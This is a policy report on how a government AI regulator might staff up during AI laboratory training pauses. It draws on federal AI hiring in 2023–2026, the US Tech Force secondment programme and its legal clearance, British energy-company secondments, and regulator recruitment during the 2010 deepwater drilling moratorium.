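The government hired directly into agencies and through three existing programmes. The US Digital Service, a White House team, recruited senior technologists. The Presidential Innovation Fellows were also senior and spent a year advising an agency. The US Digital Corps took people early in their careers for two years and then offered them a permanent federal job.

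| Route | Rise in AI applications | AI hires to 31 March 2024 | Planned April to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% | 1 | 7 |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps | 176% | 0 | 52 |
| Agencies hiring directly | about 200% | more than 150 | not given |

The total of about 172 covers "AI and AI-enabling roles", which included lawyers, economists, product managers and technical recruiters as well as people who build models. Some of the 172 had probably applied before the order, because federal hiring takes so long. Agencies planned to add more than 500 people by September 2025 and reported that they needed another 350. The Defense Department counted its hires separately and planned to have hired more than 9,000 people by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, a number that must include many ordinary technical jobs.

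The Office of Personnel Management made hiring easier by granting direct-hire authority for AI posts in six occupations and allowing temporary AI appointments of up to four years. About 30% of AI job notices then used the direct-hire authority. The Department of Homeland Security relied on it to recruit its AI Corps, a planned group of 50. The department had made its first 10 hires by late June 2024, nearly eight months after the October 2023 executive order on AI, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024).

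By October 2024 the White House was reporting 250 AI hires (Frazier, 2025, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*), 78 more than in March. The three programmes had planned 72 hires for the spring and summer, so if they kept to their plans, the agencies hired almost nobody else in those months. The White House may also have changed what it counted.

The task force did not report where recruits had worked before. It noted that companies were cutting their trust and safety staff, the people who deal with abuse of online products, and presented the hiring drive as a chance to invest in that skill. The order itself also generated a lot of publicity, and nobody separated the effect of that publicity on applications from the effect of the layoffs.

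### The recruits after January 2025

New federal employees usually serve a probationary period of one or two years, during which they have little protection against dismissal. Many people hired in the AI drive were still on probation when President Trump took office. In February 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs dismissed 1,000 of its 43,000 probationary staff, sparing those who directly cared for veterans. The Office of Personnel Management dismissed its probationary staff and gave them less than an hour to leave the building (Government Executive, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of the AI testing centre, reportedly planned to dismiss 497 staff.

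The dismissals also affected experienced people. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recruited Victor Udoewa in 2023 to redesign how health data moves between organisations. He had worked for several federal agencies since 2009 and had been at the CDC for over a year, but it still dismissed him as a probationary worker. It later took him back, fired him again, and then sent him a letter saying he was officially laid off. In September 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that the mass dismissals were unlawful. He did not order the government to reinstate anyone, partly because many of the dismissed workers had found other jobs.

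Only about 450 of the 19,519 technology and telecommunications staff who left the government between 20 January and the end of 2025 were laid off, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). Others retired, resigned or accepted an offer of several months' paid leave before leaving. Many of them say they did not leave voluntarily, because their agencies had threatened layoffs or become unpleasant places to work. After new hires, the net loss was 17,228, about 69 times the 250 people the AI hiring drive had brought in by October 2024.

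The administration closed 18F, an in-house technology consultancy of about 90 people at the General Services Administration, in one weekend. It turned the Digital Service, which had more than 200 staff in early 2024, into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk initially led. The administration fired dozens of Digital Service staff in February, and more than 20 others later resigned, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How Trump's OPM director wants to attract tech talent* (2025). The Innovation Fellows program continued on a smaller scale, with 17 new fellows in 2026 compared with 34 planned for 2024.

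The government has not published how many of the 250 AI recruits stayed. Michelle Amante of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, said the cuts had fallen on newer technology staff but complained of a "lack of transparency" about the numbers.

The best substitute evidence comes from the Digital Corps, and it suggests the opposite. The task force expected the Corps to hire 80 fellows in 2024 for two years. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reports that 71 fellows graduated in summer 2026 and that 87% of them, or about 62, were staying in government. If the Corps hired as many as it planned, nearly nine in ten completed the fellowship despite the upheaval. Kuang directs the programme and was celebrating it, but the figures are specific enough to take seriously. The fellows were early in their careers,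 though, and had the prospect of a permanent job.

### Whether applications rose more than hires

Applications to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) grew faster than hires. In the 2023 fiscal year, applications rose 23% while the number of people starting work rose 16%. The gap was wider late in 2023, when applications were up 15% on a year earlier and starts were up 1%. Part of that gap was delay, since managers had selected 40% more candidates, many of whom had yet to start. These figures mostly cover nurses, doctors and other health staff, who made up most of VA's hires.

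The gap between applicants and hires was larger in the AI drive. The Digital Service attracted 3,109 new applicants and hired 23 technologists, or one in 135. It expected to hire eight of the 507 applicants with AI-related skills. The task force did not report AI hires for an earlier period, so the growth in hires cannot be compared with the near-quadrupling of applications.

At a job fair in autumn 2023, 32 agencies advertised about 100 roles to 4,500 people and made more than 100 hires. The number of funded posts seems to have limited hiring more than the supply of willing candidates did. A pause could therefore bring an AI regulator many more applications without adding many staff, unless Congress had already funded the vacancies. The extra applicants would still be of some use to a regulator that needs only a few senior people, because it could choose better ones.

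### Whether insecure jobs put people off

Federal work used to offer stability in exchange for lower pay. The public administration scholar Don Moynihan argues in *Government can't attract tech talent while Trump is pushing them out* that recruiters for government technology jobs relied on stability and a sense of mission, and that the Trump administration's cuts severely weakened both. There is some evidence that stability attracted people before 2025. Government Executive's *The class of 2024 is applying to more government jobs* (2024) reports that students graduating that year applied to more government jobs as technology hiring slowed, and that one of them named job security as a significant reason.

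When Nextgov/FCW asked Scott Kupor, the former venture capitalist who runs the Office of Personnel Management, whether the turmoil had hurt recruitment, he answered "unequivocally no". He thinks that nobody has a job for life any more, and that the government should offer young engineers interesting problems and skills they can later take to a company. His US Tech Force, a programme of two-year government jobs for engineers, had 6,000 applicants for about 1,000 places by February 2026, which gives his view some support.

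Six thousand applications do not settle the question, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the dismissals, or how many came from people with a good alternative. A fall in applications would also be hard to interpret, because it could reflect fewer openings. Government employers cut their job postings more sharply than any other employers in 2025 because of hiring freezes, according to Handshake's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026).

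The argument from lost stability is most convincing for people like VA's existing IT staff, whose average age was 50 in early 2023 and many of whom presumably planned to stay until they could draw a pension. It is weaker for frontier researchers, who have very well-paid alternatives and can be back at a laboratory within weeks of losing a government job. UK AISI has recruited such people on two-year terms. But if a new administration closes their unit six months after they join, as one closed 18F, they will have given up half a year of vesting shares, and perhaps sold the rest, for work that nobody will use. The dismissals of 2025 probably deter them more because of this risk than because they fear unemployment, though no survey of laboratory staff has tested this.

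### Laid-off engineers and paid researchers

A laid-off engineer compares a federal salary with severance pay that will soon run out, while an idled laboratory researcher compares it with full pay and shares that keep vesting. At the hypothetical grant's rate of $100,000 a month, the $18,000 that VA's special rate added to a year's salary is worth less than six days of vesting. Private technology workers earned an average base salary of almost $110,000 in 2022 and federal ones a little over $80,000, according to ITPro Today's *Tech Layoffs Create Rare Chance for Federal Recruiters to Snag Talent*. Raising federal pay by a fifth would narrow that gap considerably, but would hardly change the gap for a laboratory researcher.

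People laid off in 2022 were not going to get their jobs back, so a department that took 109 days to hire could still recruit those who had not found other work. Researchers idled by a pause, however, know roughly when their work will resume, and in the 2026 pauses it resumed in less than 109 days.

The invented high case for a pause assumed that 1.4% of idled staff would move into government. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hired at most 1% of the people who lost their jobs in the 2022 layoffs, and that assumes all 1,000 of its hires came from that group. The share for the whole government could be somewhat higher, because other agencies were also recruiting. But the laid-off workers had lost their income, and VA was running a recruitment campaign to fill 1,000 vacancies. Researchers whom a laboratory is still paying would have less reason to move, so the high case now looks too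 high for them.

The work is also different. VA needed people to build websites, manage products and defend networks, and most experienced software engineers can do one of those jobs with ordinary tools. People who train frontier models need large amounts of computing power and access to the models. In the task force's survey of 161 federal employees in 36 agencies, about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. A laboratory researcher might therefore spend the first month trying to get computing power, while a laid-off web developer could already be fixing a benefits website.

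## Company staff on loan to government

Researchers still on a laboratory's payroll have little reason to resign for a federal job, but they could work for the government on loan without resigning. Under a secondment, an employee works for another body for a fixed time and keeps the right to return. A paused laboratory could keep its team together while some members worked for a government. The United States began borrowing managers from technology companies in 2026, though to modernise government systems, not to oversee AI. In Britain, energy companies lent staff to the department that set energy policy.

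### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the US Tech Force, a programme of about 1,000 two-year engineering jobs, in December 2025. Most recruits would be early in their careers. Axios' *Trump turns to Big Tech for AI government workforce* (2025) gave their pay as $135,000 to $195,000, while Jacobs' *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* gave it as $150,000 to $200,000. OPM hires these engineers in the ordinary way, but it also planned to borrow about 100 experienced managers from partner companies. They would take unpaid leave from their companies, draw a federal salary and lead the younger recruits.

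Tech Force had 37 partners by June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They included OpenAI, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Google Public Sector, which sells to governments. Anthropic, which later announced the longest pause of 2026, was not a partner, perhaps because of its dispute with the Pentagon, so it had no arrangement to lend staff. Partners agree to nominate employees for temporary service. They also provide training and help recruits find industry jobs afterwards.

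The programme filled slowly. In April OPM sent agencies lists of more than 700 vetted candidates. By late May agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. About 60 had started by June. On 17 November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the programme had "just about 500 engineers", according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. This was half the target, 11 months into the programme.

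Kupor gave no breakdown by agency, but the Treasury seems to have taken a large share. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, wrote in April that he had recruited more than 100 people, though FedScoop could not establish whether they had started (*OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). The housing department was still running background checks in May on the people it had chosen. NASA and the Pentagon have their own branches of the programme, and the Pentagon launched its branch, War Force, in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

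Officials blamed the delays on familiar hiring obstacles. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said her personnel office might need a month to process new arrivals. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security approvals for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn in August that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult. His agency temporarily put him on administrative leave over the post.

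The managers have arrived even more slowly. The first started at OPM around the beginning of June, more than five months after the launch. At that point, about 15 others were waiting for an agency. If all of them have since started, the government has borrowed about a sixth of the managers it planned to.

### The ban on a second paymaster

A legal question caused part of the delay. Section 209 of the federal criminal code bans executive branch employees from receiving a salary or salary supplement for their government work from anyone but the government. Both the payer and the recipient commit an offence. The ban is meant to keep officials from having divided loyalties.

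Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in restricted stock units, which become shares over time. Staff on unpaid leave are still employed, so their shares keep vesting while the government pays their salary. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this an "existential challenge" for the Tech Force programme, since nearly everyone he wanted to borrow held such stock. When the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the programme, it was unclear whether some managers would have to leave their employers entirely.

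The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), an opinion dated 3 March, settled most of the matter in OPM's favour. The department's lawyers look for an "intentional, direct link" between the payment and the government work, and they weigh six factors:

1. whether the company and the agency have substantial dealings;
2. whether the employee could influence the government on the company's behalf;
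3. whether the company states that it is paying for government service;
4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
5. whether the company makes the same payments to people outside government;
6. whether it distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service.

The lawyers considered a hypothetical employee who was granted company shares in December 2024, before anyone discussed lending the employee to the government. The shares vest on the same dates whether the employee is at work, on parental leave or at a federal agency, so the lawyers treated them as a reward for earlier work and an incentive to stay with the company.

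The permission covers only shares the company has already granted. A new grant during the loan could count as pay for government work, and the department advised companies to make any discretionary award before they nominate someone. Leave should also be open to people who want it for other reasons. Offering it only for federal service would suggest that the company was paying for that service, as would giving people who went into government better health insurance than others on comparable leave.

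A laboratory could satisfy these conditions, but only if it planned ahead. If it announced a pause and offered extra shares to anyone who volunteered for a regulator, it would be doing what the department warned against.

The opinion binds the whole executive branch, not just Tech Force, so OPM could in principle design a similar programme for AI oversight. But the lawyers assumed that a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customer would be lending someone to an agency where it was a minor supplier. They also assumed that the employee would work on discrete projects below the policy level and stay out of anything affecting the company. Almost none of these assumptions hold for CAISI, which is tiny and whose work mostly concerns a handful of laboratories. An engineer there could affect how the government sees their own employer. The first two factors would therefore count against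 the loan. The lawyers suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might be prudent not to lend it staff, although they didn't think the law required this. They also left share awards at start-ups out of their analysis, so the opinion gives less support to a laboratory that is still private.

### Schemes in which the company keeps paying

Some exchange schemes also let the company keep paying the salary. These need a basis in statute, and Congress has created few of them, mostly for single agencies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021). The Defense Department has one for technology staff, under which a private employee on loan may continue to receive pay and benefits from the company (eCFR, *Terms and conditions*). The Veterans Affairs scheme is meant to take 18 to 30 private-sector professionals a year, for a year each, which gives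 an idea of the usual scale.

The Department of Homeland Security uses a different power, which lets an agency appoint experts for up to a year if they agree in writing to work without federal pay. An agency can use it only where an appropriation or another statute authorises it. Under this power, Customs and Border Protection borrowed a Disney executive, who advised it on managing airport queues. A government-wide exchange for IT staff also allowed loans of three months to a year, but Congress let it lapse in 2007.

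Schedule A(r) also allows any agency to set up an industry exchange with OPM's approval, though the Partnership for Public Service could not find an agency that had used it for this. Schedule A(r) is a hiring power and does not lift the ban on outside salaries, so CAISI would still have to pay a loaned engineer's salary.

The best-known federal scheme for borrowing staff, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, excludes companies. It covers universities, non-profits and state, local and tribal governments, and either side can pay the salary or the two can share it. An Anthropic engineer could not use it, but a professor could, and perhaps so could a researcher at a non-profit such as METR. The government can therefore borrow people who have left laboratories for universities or independent evaluators, without asking them to take a federal salary. CAISI's parent agency also hosts visiting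 researchers from industry without making them federal employees. That may be the easiest way to bring in a laboratory engineer to build testing tools, but a visitor cannot make official decisions.

### An engineer on loan for nine months

Suppose a laboratory pays an engineer a salary of $400,000, and the engineer also holds the share grant described earlier, which vests at $100,000 a month. The engineer then works for the government for nine months. Unless the laboratory keeps paying the engineer, the government pays $197,200 a year, the top of CAISSI's advertised 2026 range. All the figures except the federal salary are invented.

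| Route | Who pays the salary | Salary over nine months | Shares vesting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resign and join | Government | $147,900 | none | $147,900 |
| Unpaid leave, as in Tech Force | Government | $147,900 | $900,000 | $1,047,900 |
| Exchange scheme | Laboratory | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1,200,000 |

An engineer who stayed at the laboratory would receive $1.2 million over the nine months. Resigning would therefore reduce the engineer's income for that period by about 88%, compared with about 13% for unpaid leave. The March opinion does far more to close the pay gap than any special salary rate could, and it costs the government nothing. The laboratory saves $300,000 in salary and is likely to get the engineer back, since an engineer who didn't return would lose the unvested shares.

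New shares are the exception. If the laboratory's annual top-up of share grants falls during the loan, including the engineer is legally risky. A grant that rewards only past work could be lawful, but the Justice Department would closely examine a discretionary award to someone the company knew was working in government.

The engineer in the earlier example may also be ineligible for leave. In one version of the Justice Department's hypothetical, the company required two years' service and a strong performance record before employees could take leave for public service. The engineer, with 18 months at Anthropic, would not qualify under the same rule.

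The engineer would be recused from matters affecting the laboratory for the whole loan, because they would still work there. At the Treasury this would mean avoiding a few contracts, and at CAISI it would mean avoiding the laboratory's models altogether. A scheme like the Defense Department's would also bar the engineer from seeing non-public information of business value. It would bar them from "inherently governmental" work, meaning decisions that only officials should make, unless the secretary asked them to do it.

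The timing is awkward for the laboratory too. If it lent the engineer on the first day of a six-week pause, training would restart with more than seven months of the loan left. It could ask for a shorter loan, but six weeks would barely cover the paperwork and introductions. The loan would also take the engineer off the safety work that the restart depends on.

### Energy companies in a British ministry

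In Britain, a government department can borrow a company's employee through an inward secondment. The employee stays on the company's payroll, and the department may refund some or all of the cost. Secondments need no open competition, and Britain has no equivalent of section 209, so a laboratory could lend an engineer to UK AISI without the legal work that OPM had to do. Google DeepMind's London staff would be the obvious candidates, since most would need no visa.

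The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), which existed from 2008 to 2016, took staff on secondment from companies that had a great deal to gain from policy. The Guardian reported in 2011 that energy companies had lent about 50 people to government over roughly four years. That year Caroline Lucas, then the Green Party's only MP, wrote to the head of the civil service to warn of a perception that companies could lend people "in return for access to ministers", according to a copy of a later press article on News Sniffer. She received no reply.

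The criticism returned in December 2012, when *Energy company staff working at climate ministry* (Carrington, 2012) showed, from documents released under freedom of information law, that almost two dozen people from companies including British Gas and npower were working in the department. Shell and ConocoPhillips also had staff there, and some civil servants had gone to work at energy companies. Joss Garman of Greenpeace told The Independent that nobody would believe the companies were lending staff "out of charity".

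DECC had reported far fewer secondees. In May 2012, in reply to a freedom of information request that asked only about fossil fuels, it counted two secondees connected with that industry, about 0.1% of its staff (DECC 2012). The press count came seven months later and included other energy companies, such as owners of nuclear plants and wind farms, which probably explains most of the difference. Even two dozen secondees would have been under 2% of the department's staff. But share of staff is a poor measure of influence, because one person drafting the rules for a subsidy can have more influence than many people in other teams.

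The government's more general defence was that secondments brought in specialist skills that officials lacked. Its protection against conflicts of interest was weak, because the standard contract left it to secondees to make sure, as best they could, that none arose. A secondee might judge an issue harmless to the public because they saw it as their employer did.

The government was paying most of the secondees, and Lucas called it "outrageous" that taxpayers should pay. American law is based on the opposite concern, that officials will be loyal to whoever pays them. Either arrangement will attract criticism if the lender has a stake in the department's decisions. A department avoids much of this problem by borrowing staff from organisations with no such stake. David MacKay, DECC's chief scientific adviser from 2009 to 2014, was on loan from the University of Cambridge, and DECC also listed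 secondees from the energy regulator, Ofgem. AI regulators would have fewer such lenders, because few universities can train a frontier model.

### Loyalty and rivals' secrets

Supporters of loans argue that they are fast and bring in current knowledge. A laboratory engineer knows how companies train models this year, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a series of short loans could keep a regulator better informed than one permanent hire. But the first Tech Force manager took five months, longer than the 100 days an average federal hire used to take. Some of that delay won't recur now that the question of shares is settled, but matching people to agencies and checking their backgrounds still takes time. Kupor did not promise a shortcut through security clearance, only that agencies would be as "efficient" as possible.

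Critics of Tech Force, including people who had run government ethics programmes, worried about divided loyalties. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer such a person would be more loyal to. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington preferred a simpler rule that people leave their company before doing the government's work.

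Brown's rule would remove the salary link and the unvested shares, but not the expectation of going back. Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported that Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was returning in July 2026 to his former employer Palantir, a Tech Force partner. The rule would also restore the $900,000 loss that the March opinion removed, so it would probably deter most of the government's candidates from laboratories.

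The available safeguards are financial disclosure, ethics training, a written statement by the company that it isn't paying for government service, and recusal. Recusal is the most important, and the Justice Department relied on it. It suits a manager rebuilding a benefits website, but it would rule out much of the job for an engineer on loan to CAISI. Without recusal, though, the loan would lose its legal basis.

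Rivals' secrets are a harder problem, because an engineer can be loyal to the public and still learn something useful to their employer. People who test unreleased models learn what a competitor will launch next and which safeguards fail. An engineer from OpenAI who watched a test of Anthropic's next model might learn that a method OpenAI had abandoned does work. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for a federal employee to disclose such information without authority. But the Act punishes disclosure rather than private use, and it would be hard to prove that a researcher back at OpenAI had chosen an experiment because of something they remembered.

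The Defense Department keeps staff on loan from companies away from commercially valuable information. CAISSI could do the same by barring them from every American company's unreleased models. It would have a strong practical reason to, because laboratories submit those models voluntarily and one could stop if it saw a competitor's employee on the testing team. A single badly placed loan might lose a testing body access that mattered more than the engineer's skills. A regulator with legal powers could demand the models anyway, though it would face a dispute over who was allowed to see them.

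With both bars in place, lent engineers could still build test software, help assess Chinese models that anyone can download, and teach permanent staff how companies run large training jobs. Teaching is probably their best use. The Institute for Law and AI's analysis *US Tech Force* suggests that companies could extend the training they give Tech Force recruits to other technical staff in government, and an engineer on loan could provide that training without seeing a competitor's files.

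In a joint stop or a legal halt, a government would most urgently need to check that each company had stopped training. Engineers on loan from those companies could not do this, because they would be inspecting either their own employer or a competitor's computing clusters.

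## Oil engineers and their regulator during the 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

The 2010 US moratorium on deepwater oil drilling was a legal halt, unlike the 2026 AI pauses. At the time, the agency that regulated the drillers was trying to hire people who understood drilling.

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP off Louisiana, exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and the blowout caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. A federal judge blocked the order on 22 June, so Salazar issued a second one on 12 July, due to run until 30 November. He lifted it in October, but the government approved almost no new deepwater wells until early 2011. He also replaced the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management,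 Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which the Interior Department split in October 2011 into one bureau for leasing and another for safety.

The old regulator had far less expertise than the oil industry. One federal employee told the staff of the presidential commission on the spill that industry had ten times the government's expertise in containing a deepwater blowout, according to Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010). Senior officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over the containment effort, and both said they would hire a major oil company.

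### Jobs lost and crews kept

While the suspension was still in force, an inter-agency government report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs across the five Gulf states. Officials estimated that oil companies would spend about $1.8 billion less on drilling over the six months, and divided that by $92,136, a standard figure for the spending that supports one job, to get about 19,500 jobs. They then counted only 40% to 60% of that total, because firms are reluctant to dismiss people during a stop they know is temporary, and because BP was spending heavily on the clean-up. The officials admitted they did not know the exact discount to apply.

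Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, estimated the loss at 19,536 jobs and criticised the government for not disclosing its survey methods. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's lobby group, publicised his figure in *Moratorium Could Cost Nearly 20,000 Gulf Jobs* (2010). API also described his figure as 40% to 60% higher than the official estimate, but it was 63% to 144% higher. Without the discount, the government's calculation gives exactly Mason's figure, so the two sides mostly disagreed about how much a temporary stop differs from a permanent one.

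Most of the lost jobs in either estimate were at suppliers, shops and other businesses that depended on drilling. The rig workers matter more to a regulator looking for recruits. In April 2010 the Gulf had 46 deepwater rigs with about 9,700 workers. The inter-agency report estimated that an average of 31 rigs would stand idle during the suspension. At 233 workers per rig, that would idle about 7,200 people.

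To find out what happened to the workers, officials interviewed drilling contractors, oil companies and well service firms, promising them confidentiality. These companies had first-hand knowledge of more than half of the largest rigs. Based on the interviews, officials assumed that 15% of the drilling contractors' staff on idle rigs lost their jobs, and that 20% of the well service staff lost theirs or went to work outside the Gulf. An average of four rigs had left the region, and officials also counted everyone on those, although many had probably gone with their rigs. The total came to about 2,000 workers.

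Nearly half of the 2,000 worked on the departed rigs. The other 1,100 or so worked on idle rigs that stayed. They made up 15% of all idled workers, and some of them had only moved to another region. That 15% falls between the 5% and 20% of idled staff who leave their company in the hypothetical cases for an AI pause.

The companies told officials they had kept their crews mainly because rehiring or replacing such specialised people would be expensive. Many moved crews to maintenance and upgrades, much as Anthropic moved researchers to security work in 2026. A few oil companies also shifted some spending to drilling on land. Drilling contracts made it easier to keep crews. An oil company leases a rig for a long period and owes a daily fee whether or not it drills. That fee, roughly half the cost of a working rig, covers the contractor's crew, so contractors could keep paying idle workers.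 The leases also helped keep rigs in the Gulf, where 41 of the 46 remained on 10 September. BP had set up a $100 million fund that paid workers who lost their jobs up to $30,000 each, which gave them some time to wait for drilling to restart.

Few people seem to have claimed unemployment benefits because of the suspension. By mid-September, Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas had recorded 820 such claims out of more than 300,000 in total, though self-employed workers could not claim. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, later found that employment and wages in Louisiana's oil-intensive parishes had risen on balance. His result combines the effects of the suspension and the clean-up, on which BP said it had spent over $8 billion by early September, so it can't show how many rig workers stayed with their employers. It suggests, however, that those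 who left had other local work available.

The companies expected to keep their crews as long as the moratorium seemed likely to end within six months, but told officials they could not do so through a longer suspension.

### A recruitment drive that peaked after the suspension

In September 2010 the regulator had about 60 inspectors for some 3,500 rigs and platforms in the Gulf, as Daly reported in *New inspectors headed to BOEMRE*. Salazar announced that month that $29 million in emergency money from Congress would pay for more inspectors, better training and stronger enforcement. He hoped to hire hundreds of inspectors. By then, idle crews had been waiting for more than three months.

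Michael Bromwich, director of the new regulator, toured universities with strong petroleum engineering programmes. The agency offered to repay graduates' student loans and, according to BOEMRE (2011), asked engineers' associations to encourage retired members to apply. On 9 November, weeks after Salazar lifted the suspension, Bromwich told the presidential commission that more than 500 people had applied in the week after the agency announced new posts. He hoped to add 200 inspectors, engineers and environmental scientists.

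The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted the results in *Oil and Gas* (2014). The numbers of staff in post are averages over the year shown and the year before. Each federal fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Petroleum engineers in post | Engineers hired | Inspectors in post | Inspectors hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
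| 2010 | 152.5 | 11 | 66.5 | 6 |
| 2011 | 159 | 18 | 74.5 | 28 |
| 2012 | 178 | 21 | 89 | 21 |

Fiscal 2010 ended on 30 September, so it covers all but the last days of the suspension. The regulator hired 17 engineers and inspectors that year, some of them before the blowout. It hired 88 over the next two years, when most of the drillers had gone back to work or soon would. A single week's applications outnumbered those posts by more than five to one, which suggests the agency had no shortage of interested people, though GAO didn't report how many were qualified.

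Even a modest increase in staff affected how much the regulator could inspect. GAO estimated that with 14 more inspectors for production platforms, the regulator could visit all or almost all of the Gulf's platforms once a year, and that with 28 more it could also make further visits to some of the riskiest.

Slow hiring explains part of the delay. The Interior Department took an average of 190 days to fill a job in fiscal 2009. At that pace, someone who applied on 28 May 2010, the first day of the suspension, would have started work on 4 December. The offshore bureaus were still about as slow in the winter of 2012, taking an average of 197 days to hire a petroleum engineer and 182 to hire an inspector. In August 2012 the safety bureau cut the time managers had to choose among eligible applicants from 90 days to 30. GAO couldn't tell which other stages caused the delays because the department's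 records were poor, and some of them showed hires that took no time at all.

### What the regulator could pay

The drilling ban did not make engineers cheaper to hire. In 2009 petroleum engineers in the private sector earned about a third more than those in the federal government. The gap grew to 49% in 2010, the year of the ban, and to 66% in 2012, when private-sector engineers averaged $161,050 and federal engineers $96,920. Companies evidently expected drilling to return, and new techniques for extracting oil on land were creating jobs for the same engineers.

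The government was also slow to respond on pay. In February 2011 the Interior Department asked the Office of Personnel Management for higher rates in the Gulf, but was refused because of a freeze on federal pay. Congress then allowed a 25% increase in base pay for geologists, geophysicists and petroleum engineers in the Gulf offices, starting in fiscal 2012, more than a year after the blowout. The increase did not cover inspectors, and staff in Lake Jackson, Texas, got nothing from it because their existing supplement for local living costs was already worth more. Even with the full 25%, an engineer on the average federal salary would have earned about $121,000, and the private average was still a third higher.

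Bureau managers thought the pay increase had helped keep some specialists. But in 2016 GAO found that the department had never evaluated whether its measures to hire and keep such staff were working, so the higher rates provide little evidence about how a raise affects recruitment.

Federal rules also let the offshore regulator pay recruitment bonuses of up to 25% of base pay without asking Congress, but in the three years to September 2012 it gave them to only three of the 105 petroleum engineers and inspectors it hired. Elsewhere in the department, tight budgets and confusion over a government-wide limit on such payments seem to have discouraged managers from offering them. Officials at the offshore regulator said some candidates had turned down jobs despite the bonus.

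Some people joined the regulator for reasons other than pay. Rig jobs often mean two weeks at a time offshore, while the regulator's inspectors rarely spend more than a few nights away. One manager told GAO that some recruits had left industry to see more of their families.

The recruits did not return to industry in large numbers at first either. In fiscal 2012 about 7% of the safety bureau's petroleum engineers and 10% of its inspectors left, compared with 9% of staff in other federal agencies. Only about 2% of each group resigned, and the others who left retired or had other reasons. The onshore regulator, which competed with a boom in shale drilling, lost 22% of its petroleum engineers that year.

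Even so, the department's oil and gas offices reported almost 200 vacancies during 2012, nearly 90% of which took more than three months to fill. Of the 20 offices that were short of inspectors, 13 said they did fewer inspections as a result. Some borrowed staff from another office, which then fell behind with its own work.

### How many recruits came from idle rigs

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the regulator's recruits came from rigs that the suspension had stopped. The closest figure comes from official forms that reporters obtained for Associated Press' *Gulf oil industry-gov't ties persist* (2011). Of the 109 employees involved in Gulf inspections, ten had joined since August 2008 from a company they might otherwise have policed. Most of the recent hires came from Island Operating, a contractor whose staff worked on production platforms. The suspension did not stop production,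 so probably few of them were idle when they applied.

Even if all ten had come from idle rigs, they would be 0.14% of the 7,200 idled workers. In the hypothetical AI pause, the government hires 0.175% of idled staff in the low case and 1.4% in the high case. The count of ten leaves out former employees of well service firms and recruits who arrived after July 2011. But 1.4% of the idled oil workers would be about 100 people, more than the 88 engineers and inspectors the regulator hired from every source in the next two fiscal years. The drilling ban therefore could not have matched the high case.

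### The recusal rule

In August 2010, while the agency was preparing to recruit from industry, Bromwich told its staff to stay away from companies they had ties to. His *Policy Regarding Interference with the Performance of Official Duties* applied two tests to employees of the district offices, which inspect rigs and platforms.

- An employee may not do any official work relating to a former employer for two years after leaving it, if that company operates wells or platforms or drills for those who do.
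- An employee must ask to stay out of any work relating to a company that employs a relative or personal friend with whom they have regular social contact. A neighbour they know only slightly doesn't count.

While managers consider a request, the employee can't work on the facility it concerns. An inspector who discovers a friend on a platform halfway through an inspection finishes it and reports the friendship afterwards. If the managers decide there was a conflict, another inspector has to repeat the inspection.

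The rule was a response to years of misconduct. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that 13 officials in Colorado and Washington had influenced contracts, worked part-time as oil consultants or had sexual relationships with oil company staff. A later investigation found that inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, commonly accepted gifts from companies. The inspector general also reported that one of them had inspected Island's platforms four times in the summer of 2008 while negotiating a job with the company, which he then took. Larry Williamson, the district manager, told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Many of his inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

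The two-year bar would not have stopped the inspector who was negotiating with Island, because it applies to past employers. The criminal law on financial interests already covered officials seeking a job with a company, but prosecutors declined to act on the investigators' findings. A Senate bill would have barred inspectors from working for the industry for two years after leaving, but it had stalled by July 2011.

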